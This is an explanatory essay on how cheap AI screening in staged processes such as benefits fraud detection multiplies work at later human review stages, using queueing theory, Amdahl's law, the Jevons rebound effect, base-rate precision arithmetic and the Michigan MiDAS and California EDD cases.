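# When automating one stage of a process multiplies the volume flowing through the rest

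## How a cheaper stage puts pressure on the stages after it

Organisations that handle many cases, such as benefits agencies, courts, insurers and scientific journals, usually split the work into stages. Some staff sort incoming cases, others examine some of them more closely, someone decides, and someone else hears complaints about the decision. AI systems can now do some of the sorting, checking and drafting for a tiny fraction of what staff time costs, while the other stages still depend on people. When one stage becomes this cheap, the organisation tends to put more cases through it, and the same number of people must handle the extra cases at later stages.

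A benefits agency, for example, pays people a monthly sum, and some of them receive more than the rules allow, often because their income or household changed and their file wasn't updated. A screener reads files and flags the ones that look wrong. For each flagged file, a reviewer writes to the person to ask for bank statements or a tenancy agreement, then works out the correct amount. A decision-maker then leaves the payment alone, cuts it, stops it or demands money back. Anyone who disagrees can appeal, and an appeals officer goes through the file again.

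Each of these four steps is a stage that receives cases, does something to them and passes some of them on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, also treats jobs as sequences of steps, which can be manual, "augmented" or automated. A person does the manual steps. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person verifies it. In an automated step, the AI's output goes straight into another AI step without a person checking it first. In this model, verifying a report takes a person the same effort whether AI only wrote the report or also ran the analysis behind it, but the AI is more likely to have made a mistake in the longer chain. Chaining steps therefore reduces the number of human checks but leaves more errors to catch at the one that remains.

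The capacity of a stage is the hours of work it can supply in a given period, and its utilisation is the share of those hours that incoming work uses. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to offices that work with AI. They write utilisation as ρ = λm/C, where λ is the number of cases that arrive per unit of time, m the average human hours per case and C the capacity. Once ρ reaches 1, work arrives at least as fast as the team can clear it and waiting times grow without limit. They also warn against reading C as headcount, since the scarce hours usually belong to a narrower group, such as senior reviewers or the specialists who handle escalations. An agency may employ 2,000 people but have only a dozen who can settle a disputed self-employment case. If those dozen limit how many cases the whole process can finish, their stage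 is the bottleneck.

Two agencies can make the same number of mistakes and hurt people very differently. A process's harm profile describes who it harms, how many, how badly, and who must do the work of putting it right. Someone wrongly flagged whose payments continue during the review loses an afternoon looking for papers. If the agency suspends payments until the review is over, the same person may be unable to pay the rent. Screening can also harm people by missing overpayments, since a person whose overpayment goes unnoticed this year may face a larger debt next year.

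The last part of the definition, who does the repair work, is easy to overlook because much of that work never appears in an agency's accounts. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses an established division of the burdens on citizens who deal with government into learning costs (finding out the rules), compliance costs (forms, documents, deadlines) and psychological costs, which include having to explain the same case repeatedly. A person who appeals against a wrong decision bears all three. An agency can therefore cut its own spending per case while the total work, its own and the claimants', goes up.

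### What one fast stage does for the whole process

The best-known statement of the problem comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) argued that linking many processors would not make computers vastly faster. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for organising and moving data, and this housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could do little to speed it up. Even with a separate processor for the housekeeping, Amdahl expected computers to run at no more than five to seven times their old speed, and called effort on parallel speed "wasted" unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

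Amdahl's paper has no equations. The formula that now goes by the name of Amdahl's law came out of the argument later:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole process, p is the share of total time the improved part originally took, and N is how many times faster that part has become. However large N gets, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to work with AI, replacing processors with AI agents and the parallel work with routine subtasks.

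Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives an example from chip design. If generating a candidate design takes 20% of the total time and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.235 times faster. Speeding up that step further could make the whole process at most 1.25 times faster than it was originally. In the benefits agency, suppose a file takes ten hours of staff time in total, two of them for screening. A tool that screens 20 times faster cuts the total to 8.1 hours, and one that screens instantly cuts it to eight.

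A file that takes 8.1 hours is disappointing, but it leaves nobody worse off. However, Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, and people who get a faster tool seldom keep the amount fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this objection in 1988, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* repeats it for AI, arguing that people can use the extra power to take on more routine problems in the same time. That was good news in computing, but in a process with stages it means more cases pass through the fast stage. Sometimes the number grows so much that total use of the cheaper resource rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The slow stage then has to handle whatever the fast one passes on.

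Factory managers met this version of the problem before office managers did. According to Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner's *The evolution of a management philosophy* (2007), the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt came to it in the late 1970s, when a neighbour who made chicken coops asked him for help with scheduling. Goldratt's program tripled the plant's output, but it sometimes left workstations idle, which caused trouble when other plants adopted it. Most American plants measured workers by individual efficiency, so workers would ignore the schedule and make parts for stock to look busy. Goldratt responded with a list of rules, including "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage", and in 1984 with a novel, *The Goal*, written with Jeff Cox.

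The theory of constraints holds that every system has at least one constraint that limits its output, and that running the other resources at full capacity only creates excess inventory. Managers who use the theory find the constraint, get as much as possible out of it, make everything else keep its pace, and add capacity there if they need more output. They then repeat these steps, because the constraint will have moved. Watson and colleagues cite tests in which factories run this way produced more, with less inventory and shorter lead times, than factories run by rival methods.

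Suppose the reviewers at a benefits agency can finish 120 files a week and the screeners pass on 120. A new tool lets the screeners pass on 240. The reviewers still finish 120, so after ten weeks 1,200 files are waiting, and the agency has closed as many cases as it would have without the tool. The comparison with factories is imperfect here, because surplus parts cost a factory money and take up floor space, while a surplus file belongs to someone who may be waiting to hear whether their payments will continue.

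Speeding up an early stage can help. If screening was the bottleneck and the reviewers had idle hours, more flags mean more finished cases, until the reviewers' hours run out and review becomes the bottleneck. An agency therefore has to know how busy the next stage is to predict what a screening tool will do for it, and testing the tool alone won't show that.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks in which having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task, which they call a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100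 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

Common measures of exposure to AI add up the tasks in a job that a machine could do. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that these sums mislead when tasks depend on one another, and that one should look instead at where the bottlenecks are and how automation changes workers' time around them. An agency planning to automate part of its work may therefore learn that AI can do 70% of its tasks and still not know whether it will close more cases.

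### Flagging, deciding and submitting

Cheap judgment can enter the agency's process at different points, and where it enters determines who gets the extra load.

Blake (2026), in the *Newsweek* article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the states that have invested in AI to analyse cases and flag potential problems in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme for roughly 36 million people. The states have a financial motive, because under a new federal law most of those with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs. A flag need not point to fraud, since the error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments and most errors are unintentional. But Kevin Thompson, who runs the firm 9i Capital Group, told *Newsweek* that states could also save money through stricter verification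 that makes benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify.

In Britain the flags can come from outside the agency. A 2025 law lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to report accounts that meet certain "eligibility indicators". The consumer organisation Which? lists the two examples the department has made public: more than £16,000 in savings while claiming universal credit, and an apparent stay abroad of more than four weeks while receiving pension credit. The bank passes on the holder's name, date of birth and basic account details. The department then uses its "business-as-usual" processes to decide whether to suspend payment or change the award, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). This kind of search needs little more than a list of criteria and a database, but it puts the same kind of load on the next stage as an AI model would.

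In its factsheet on the new powers, DWP promises that a human will always take part in decisions that may affect awards or eligibility. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it means the human stage must remain even as the number of flags can grow. In the theory of constraints, a rule that limits how much a system can process is called a policy constraint. How well the safeguard protects claimants will depend on how much time staff have to make these decisions.

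The agency may go further and let software decide who is eligible. Review then shrinks or disappears, and the next person to see a case is the appeals officer, who sees only claimants who understood the letter, knew they could appeal and had the energy to do it. Other claimants are left to bear any errors themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, is the notorious example. An agency that looked only at its appeals office could mistake a low number of appeals for evidence that its decisions were sound.

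Outsiders may also use AI to write applications, complaints, appeals and comments. Schmitz and colleagues call the result flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of submissions that strains whoever must answer them. They collected 84 potential cases across 11 jurisdictions, including only those in which an official or a reputable source attributed the surge to AI. The collection therefore gives a good idea of how widespread the complaint is, but not of how much of each surge AI caused. In almost all the cases, people had a language model write the text and did the rest of the procedure by hand. Many of the services were already running close to capacity.

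Patent offices are open to the same pressure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. One month is weak evidence of a trend. *Flow-by-Flow* uses such cases to argue more generally that when anyone can submit with little effort and review capacity grows slowly, volume that persistently exceeds capacity leads reviewers to sign off without really looking.

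*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) works out when giving reviewers AI as well would help a scientific journal. AI shortens review only if the capacity it adds and the bad papers it screens out together outweigh the human hours that extra submissions take up. Marginal papers hurt this balance most, because a validity check can't remove a paper that is valid but unimportant. Delays can therefore grow even as checking tools improve.

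Institutions have much more control over the volume of work in some of these situations than in others. An agency that flags too many people can flag fewer next month, but it generally cannot refuse to read a lawful application just because a machine helped write it.

### An invented agency for the arithmetic

Real agencies seldom publish all the figures needed to follow a case from screening to review, so the example below uses an invented agency and invented figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

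| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| People receiving payments | 1,000,000 |
| People overpaid | 20,000 |
| Files screened by hand each year | 50,000, picked as riskier |
| Cost of screening one file by hand | $20 |
| Files flagged each year | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% |
| Time to review one flagged file | 4 hours |
| Reviewers' hours available each year | 25,000 |
| Cost of screening one file with AI | $0.05 |

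Screening by hand costs this agency $1,000,000 a year. It flags 5,000 people, of whom 3,000 are overpaid and 2,000 are not, and misses another 17,000 who are overpaid. At 4 hours each, reviewing the flagged cases takes 20,000 of the 25,000 hours available, so the review stage is at 80% utilisation and has room for another 1,250 cases a year.

The agency then buys the AI system and runs it on all 1,000,000 files. It hires no new reviewers, and each review still takes four hours.

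## How much the volume grows when judgment becomes cheap

The agency used to spend $1,000,000 a year screening 50,000 files by hand. It now spends $50,000 a year screening 1,000,000 files at five cents each. That is 20 times as many files for a twentieth of the money, so the purchase is a success judged by the screening budget alone. Economists have argued for more than 150 years, starting with coal, about how much use grows when something becomes cheaper.

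### Jevons and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it. Some people had answered worries about running out of coal by pointing to engines and furnaces that burned less of it for the same work, and Jevons called their view "wholly a confusion of ideas". His example, which Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* retells, is the blast furnace. When a furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. Iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves.

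Britain did burn more coal, but the shortage Jevons feared never came, because miners found better ways to dig it out. Economists dropped that forecast but kept the mechanism he described. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

Energy economists now measure the rebound effect as the share of an expected saving that fails to appear. Suppose someone buys a car that goes twice as far on a litre of petrol. If they drive as much as before, they use half the fuel. If they drive 20% further because driving is cheaper, they use 40% less fuel instead of 50% less. They lose a fifth of the expected saving, so the rebound is 20%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, they use more fuel than they did with the old car. Economists call this "backfire", and it is also known as the Jevons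 paradox.

Twenty-one simulation studies of whole economies put the rebound from better energy efficiency at 58% on average, and 12 studies that used other methods put it at 71%. Most of these results come from models, whose assumptions differ widely. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) reviews the evidence and finds little support for backfire, where efficiency raises total energy use, but adds that economists still understand the economy-wide effect poorly, especially where efficiency leads to new inventions. So the typical finding for energy is a large rebound, but not one large enough to cause backfire.

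The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* argues that economists overemphasize the distinction between a rebound below 100% and backfire. The agency's figures show why this criticism is justified for a process with several stages.

### Little rebound in spending, 16 times too much work

The elasticity is the percentage by which volume rises when the cost per case falls by one per cent. If it stays the same over the whole fall in cost, then

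V₁ / V₀ = (c₀ / c₁)^ε

where V₀ and V₁ are the old and new volumes, c₀ and c₁ the old and new costs per case, and ε the elasticity. Spending is volume times cost, so it changes by

(c₀ / c₁)^(ε − 1)

When the unit cost falls, the agency's total spending rises only if the elasticity ε is above 1, which is the condition for the Jevons paradox. If ε is exactly 1, the agency spends as much as before, and if ε is below 1, it saves money.

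The agency's cost per file fell 400-fold, from $20 to $0.05, and its volume rose 20-fold. Since 20 is the square root of 400, the elasticity is 0.5. Had the agency kept to 50,000 files, it would have spent $2,500 on the AI system and saved $997,500. It actually saved $950,000, so the rebound was only about 5% of the expected saving.

Screening by hand flagged one file in ten. If the AI system flags the same share, it will produce 100,000 flags in the year. At four hours each, reviewing them would take 400,000 hours, and the agency has 25,000. Reviewers would receive sixteen years of work in one year, even though an economist would call the elasticity low.

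Far less than that is enough to fill the reviewers' week. They were at 80% utilisation, so they can handle 1.25 times the old volume, which corresponds to an elasticity of ln 1.25 / ln 400, or about 0.04. The table gives the results for four elasticities, with one file in ten flagged in each case.

| Elasticity | Files screened | Cost of screening | Hours of review needed | Share of the 25,000 hours available |
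|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | $2,500 | 20,000 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 62,500 | $3,125 | 25,000 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 224,000 | $11,200 | 89,400 | 358% |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | $50,000 | 400,000 | 1,600% |

The same calculation works for any stage. The highest elasticity the next stage can handle is the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is that stage's utilisation, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls. If the reviewers had been only half busy, they could have handled an elasticity of up to 0.12. At 95% utilisation the limit would be below 0.01, so practically any response to the lower price would overload them. The limit is higher when the cost falls less. If screening had become ten times cheaper instead of 400 times, reviewers at 80% utilisation could have handled an elasticity of 0.10.

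The flag rate would probably fall below one in ten, because staff picked the original 50,000 files for looking risky and the rest should contain fewer problems. But to stay within the 6,250 reviews the agency can do, the system would have to flag no more than one file in 160. Whether it could do that and still find the right people depends on its accuracy.

### Where the extra cases come from

A 20-fold increase can have several causes, which affect the next stage in different ways. In the agency's case, most of the growth comes from files that nobody opened before, and these are also weaker cases. Suppose finding an overpayment is worth $1,000 to the agency. At $20 a file, screening pays for itself only if the chance of an overpayment is above 2%, which is the average for all the people the agency pays. At five cents a file, the chance need only be above one in 20,000. Almost every file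 is then worth screening, but this calculation excludes the reviewer's four hours and any burden the review places on the person under suspicion.

An organisation can also check the same case more often or in more ways. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers what happens when machine evaluation becomes cheap enough to use everywhere. Jev, which TypeSafe AI named after Jevons, is an AI model that returns scores and classifications for other software to act on. In Hill's examples, a firm that used to check 10% of its transactions now checks them all, and a proposal once assessed against three criteria is now assessed against 20. Checks could also run continuously instead of from time to time, or one system could check another's output.

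These increases multiply. A firm that goes from checking a tenth of its cases to all of them, from three criteria to 20, and from yearly to monthly checks carries out 800 times as many evaluations. The benefits agency has a fixed population, but it could still reach the Jevons paradox by screening more often. Screening every file 20 times a year would cost $1,000,000, the same as the old budget, and screening every fortnight would cost $1,300,000. The amount of extra review depends on whether repeat screenings flag new people or the same ones again. An agency can avoid some of that review by keeping a record of flags its reviewers have already cleared.

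The remaining growth comes from people outside the organisation. Economists who model applications usually assume that people apply when the benefit they expect outweighs the money, time or trouble of applying. Schmitz and colleagues point out that individuals often depart from this rule, for instance because of stigma, but that it describes whole populations fairly well. When AI makes applying easier, new applicants include people who were entitled all along but found the form too difficult, and people with only a slim chance of success.

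Existing users may also send longer or more complicated submissions, which raises the hours per case. This increase also multiplies with any growth in the number of cases. For a team at 80% utilisation, 12% more cases that each take 12% longer use up all the slack. An office that counts only submissions would report modest growth and have no explanation for its backlog.

### How strongly people respond in practice

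Before the current AI systems, Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, and the number of reports rose by 33%. Schmitz and colleagues cite this as evidence that demand rises when burdens fall. To calculate an elasticity, we have to guess how much effort the app saved. If it halved the effort of making a report, the elasticity was about 0.4, and if it cut the effort by 90%, about 0.12. Either way, a 33% increase in work would push a repair crew from 80% utilisation to 106%.

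For AI itself, the best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models and pay by the token, a short chunk of text. The estimates differ widely. According to *State of AI* (2026), a price 10% lower goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Comparisons between models probably understate the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Even if the benefits agency's volume responded this weakly, a 400-fold fall in cost would raise it by 35 to 52%, more than the reviewers could handle.

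Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared sellers of the same open-source model to avoid the quality problem. Their estimated elasticity was 0.55 before they controlled for differences between models and 1.08 to 1.11 afterwards. These estimates include customers switching between sellers, which doesn't increase total use. They conclude that market-wide elasticity is well below 1 in the short run, so they don't expect a Jevons paradox from month to month. They leave open whether one could occur over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use AI.

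Switching also seems to explain part of the large response to a sale in the summer of 2026. OpenAI discounted two of its models from 27 July to 14 August, Terra by 60% and Luna by 90% for most of that period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, another OpenAI model that stayed at full price, rose by 11%. Those figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, so customers spent more on both models despite the discounts. However, about three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from OpenAI's competitors. The Jevons paradox in the title therefore holds for the two models but remains unproven for AI use as a whole.

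Over a longer period, weekly volume on the OpenRouter marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as much. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. Lower prices are only one reason for the growth, because the models also became much more capable and the marketplace attracted new customers. Tokens are also a poor count of cases. During 2026 the average request from coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, grew from 41,000 to 118,000 tokens. Longer requests use more computation but don't necessarily bring more cases to a human reviewer.

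These buyers are all software developers and firms that can change their usage from one day to the next. A public agency is likely to respond in jumps. It may run a pilot on the same 50,000 files for a year, with an elasticity of zero, and then decide at one meeting to screen everyone. The estimates help show that even weak responses matter, but they are unreliable for forecasting the workload of a particular office.

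### Where the growth stops

The benefits agency can't screen more people than the 1,000,000 it has files on. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of a tax system that accepts one return a year from each citizen, which limits how much demand AI can add, however easy it makes the paperwork. Volume can grow more in services without such a limit, where anyone may write as often and at whatever length they like. It can also grow more in services that are hard to apply to, because the difficulty has been keeping more people away.

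A ceiling like this is useful only if the next stage can handle the volume it allows. The agency's ceiling is 20 times its old volume, but its reviewers run out of time at 1.25 times. A limit of one return a year also doesn't restrict how long the return can be.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that AI systems that work through problems step by step have no saturation point, so people will keep finding uses for more computing power. This may well be true, but the number of cases can still be limited. A benefits agency that uses ten times as much computation on every file has the same number of claimants as before.

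According to Hill, cheap evaluation might not lead to more of it if the organisation has little unmet demand, the additional checks have low value, the law or professional rules limit automation, or people don't trust the system. Another reason, and the one that matters most for staged processes, is that other costs may outweigh the price of the AI. Somebody has to gather the evidence, set the criteria, send the results to the right place and deal with the exceptions, and Hill argues that the relevant price is the cost of all this together.

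Suppose an hour of a reviewer's time at the benefits agency costs $40. Every ten files screened lead to one flag and $160 of review, so review adds $16 to the cost of each screened file. The full cost per file then falls from $36 to $16.05, a little more than half. At the same elasticity of 0.5, volume would grow by about 50% instead of 20-fold. The current reviewers still couldn't handle the increase, but the agency could solve that by hiring a few people.

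The cost of review limits screening only if whoever decides how many files to screen also pays for the reviews. If screening and review have separate budgets, the screening manager pays only five cents a file and has no financial reason to stop. Neither budget covers the extra work for claimants.

### Does AI create more work for lawyers?

Many people now cite Jevons to predict what AI will do to jobs, often for a claim he did not make. Chang (2026) applies the argument to law in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*. Cheaper legal services would reach clients who can't afford a lawyer today, and low-income Americans get inadequate legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. Clients and courts would also come to expect the thoroughness that AI makes possible, and lawyers would have new tasks such as checking what the AI wrote. Chang adds that earlier tools, including word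 processing and computerised legal research, expanded the profession.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects the same for accounting and consulting and calls it the "Jevons employment effect". Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports Slok's argument but objects that it works only if there is a lot of unmet demand for memos and financial models. Angelo also points out that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs while the number of better-qualified accountants grew. Recent job figures support both sides. The investment company Vanguard found that jobs and wages grew faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations,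 employment has fallen by 13% since 2022.

*The Jevons Misunderstanding*, a newsletter essay, accepts that demand will often grow but disputes that workers will therefore be fine, because firms can reorganise production so that the extra demand bypasses workers, who then keep their jobs at lower wages.

The critics are right that the label is too loose. Jevons claimed that total coal use would rise. The equivalent claim about lawyers is that their total hours will rise, and a growing number of people with legal help doesn't establish that. By Chang's own figure, 8% of problems get adequate help now, so helping with all of them would multiply the number by 12.5. If AI also cut a lawyer's time per problem 20-fold, lawyers would spend fewer hours on these problems than they do today. Higher standards and new checking tasks would add hours back, but nobody knows how many.

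The prediction that more people will bring legal claims is better supported, because the unmet need already exists and most of it is due to price. Courts have to deal with those claims whether or not lawyers earn money from them.

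## Why screening everyone flags more innocent people

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system catches 90% of the people who receive too much money and wrongly flags 5% of those who receive the right amount. Only 20,000 of the agency's 1,000,000 people receive too much, so the second group is 49 times as large as the first. The system correctly flags 18,000 people and wrongly flags 49,000.

### How a 5% error rate makes most flags wrong

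The base rate is the share of all cases that truly have the property the agency is looking for, here 2%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without that property that get a flag anyway, here 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right. If b is the base rate, s the share of true cases the system catches and f the false positive rate, then

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

For the agency this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%.

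| | Screening by hand | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Files screened | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Right flags | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Wrong flags | 2,000 | 49,000 |
| All flags | 5,000 | 67,000 |
| Precision | 60% | 27% |
| Overpaid people missed | 17,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours of review needed | 20,000 | 268,000 |

In this example, 73% of the flags are wrong. The 5% false positive rate is easily mistaken for that figure, but it is the share of innocent people who are flagged. Overall accuracy can also mislead. A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,000 of the million files correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

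Precision can fall from 60% to 27% even if the AI judges files nearly as well as the staff did, because precision depends heavily on how many people in the pile received too much. Staff wrongly flagged 2,000 of the roughly 47,000 people in their pile who received the right amount, a false positive rate of about 4.3%. Their precision was higher because they read files they had picked as risky, where at least 6% of people received too much. If 10% of people received too much, the AI's flags would be right two times in three, and if 0.2% did, about one time in 29.

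Real rates of benefit fraud are often close to the invented 2%. DWP puts fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the 2021–22 financial year, in a written answer to an MP published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). California's unemployment agency attributed 2.3% of its 2019 payments to fraud, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). These figures are shares of money, not of people, so they are only a rough guide to how many fraudulent claimants a screener should expect to find.

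To get back to 60% precision on all 1,000,000 files, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 1.2%. It would then have 30,000 flags, which would take 120,000 hours to review. Even a system that caught 90% of the overpaid people and flagged no one else would create 72,000 hours of work, nearly three times what the reviewers can do.

### Each extension of the search reaches weaker cases

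Staff had already picked out the 50,000 riskiest files, so any files the agency adds are less suspicious. Marginal precision, the share of the *added* flags that are correct, can therefore be much lower than average precision, which still includes the strong original cases.

The table below splits the million files into four groups by risk. It assumes that staff, like the AI, caught 90% of the overpaid people in the files they read, which puts 3,333 overpaid people in the first group. The split of the other files is invented, and the AI's 90% and 5% rates are the same in every group.

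| Files, riskiest first | Overpaid people in the group | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 | 3,333 | 3,000 | 2,330 | 56% |
| Next 200,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 | 9,600 | 43% |
| Next 250,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 12,250 | 27% |
| Last 500,000 | 3,667 | 3,300 | 24,820 | 12% |

The less risky half of the files produces half of all the wrong flags and less than a fifth of the right ones. At $160 to review each flag and $1,000 gained for each overpayment found, review pays for itself only where more than 16% of flags are right. Reviewing all 67,000 flags would cost $10.7 million and find $18 million in overpayments, but $4.5 million of that cost would go to the less risky half, where review would find only $3.3 million. The agency would do better to stop at the riskiest half, which would also spare 24,820 people from sending in papers for nothing.

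An agency that screens only the files its staff consider risky may be acting on prejudice, and it will never learn whether the files it ignores are as clean as it thinks. That is a reason to screen the last group too, but the agency could find out for much less money by screening a random sample of it. A few thousand files would be enough to estimate the base rate, and would produce a few hundred flags instead of 28,000.

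Public agencies rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation. The MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023 and what proportion investigators upheld, which is the precision. In October 2026 the department replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That answer doesn't cover AI that picks claims for a general review. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing such a model on universal credit, with staff making all the decisions. The precision of those selections will matter to claimants too, even if they aren't called fraud referrals.

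### Michigan's fraud findings

The most thoroughly reviewed case of automated fraud flagging began in October 2013, when Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the agency spent $44.4 million on it and meant to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The agency soon suspected five times as many people of fraud as it had under the old system. MiDAS decided many of these cases without human review until August 2015, when the agency began having people check its findings.

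| Announced | How the agency had decided the cases | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% comes from the first batch, in which reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports. The 47.5% covers cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last two rows come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency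 completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and replace the earlier partial figures. Across all 62,784 cases in this final review, the agency reversed about 70% of its findings. The number of cases with staff involvement fell from about 28,000 in May to 22,589 in August, so the agency probably reclassified some of them.

Findings that involved a person were wrong 44% of the time, compared with 85% for those that didn't. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the investigators, because the computer may have sent them stronger cases. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

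One reason may be that the investigators and the computer relied on the same mistaken method. Of the reversals announced in May 2017, 72% stemmed from spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. This made someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have been earning while unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who starts from the same averaged wages as the computer has little reason to reach a different conclusion, so a second check is unlikely to catch the error.

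MiDAS also lacked records it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes appeal decisions and consultants' reports that point to data lost or damaged in the transfer from the old mainframe, and to faxed documents that MiDAS couldn't read after staff scanned them. MiDAS accused one landscaping worker of fraud even though he had correctly reported quitting his job. The program also examined cases going back to 2007, where the evidence was often incomplete. So the base rate can't be the only cause of the errors. But searching further back in time has the same problem as searching further down a list of suspects, because the additional cases are weaker.

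The fivefold increase allows an estimate of marginal precision. Suppose the agency used to suspect 100 people and then suspected 500. If 30% of the findings were right, as in the final review, 150 of the 500 were right. The extra 400 suspects contributed 50 of those right findings if all of the original 100 were right, and all 150 if none were. Marginal precision was therefore between about 12% and 38%, however accurate the old system was. The estimate is rough because the fivefold figure dates from soon after the launch and the review left out cases settled on appeal.

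In most of the reversals in the final review, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. In the batch announced in May, only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages when an employer wouldn't supply weekly figures, so some of the people whose findings were reversed may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud, and it might have been useful if the agency had used it only to ask people for more information.

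Michigan punished the people its automated system flagged. The state charged a penalty of four times the amount in question and could take it out of wages and tax refunds. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* recounts that people lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency's final review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. Meanwhile, the fund that collected penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Wrong flags cost the agency almost nothing at first and brought in money, so the agency could not tell from its budget that precision was low.

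### California's freeze of 1.1 million claims

In December 2020, California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), hired a contractor to give fraud scores to nearly 10 million claims from earlier in the pandemic. Based on those scores, it stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants, who had to prove their identity online or lose their accounts permanently. At least 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser. Those claimants regained access only after weeks of missed payments, the office told lawmakers (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022).

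These figures put the precision of the flags at 45% at most. That is better than the invented agency's 27%, but the harm was greater because payments stopped before the checking began. If nearly 10 million claims were scored and at least 600,000 legitimate ones were flagged, the false positive rate was at least 6%. Even at 6%, the false flags left 600,000 people without income in a pandemic winter.

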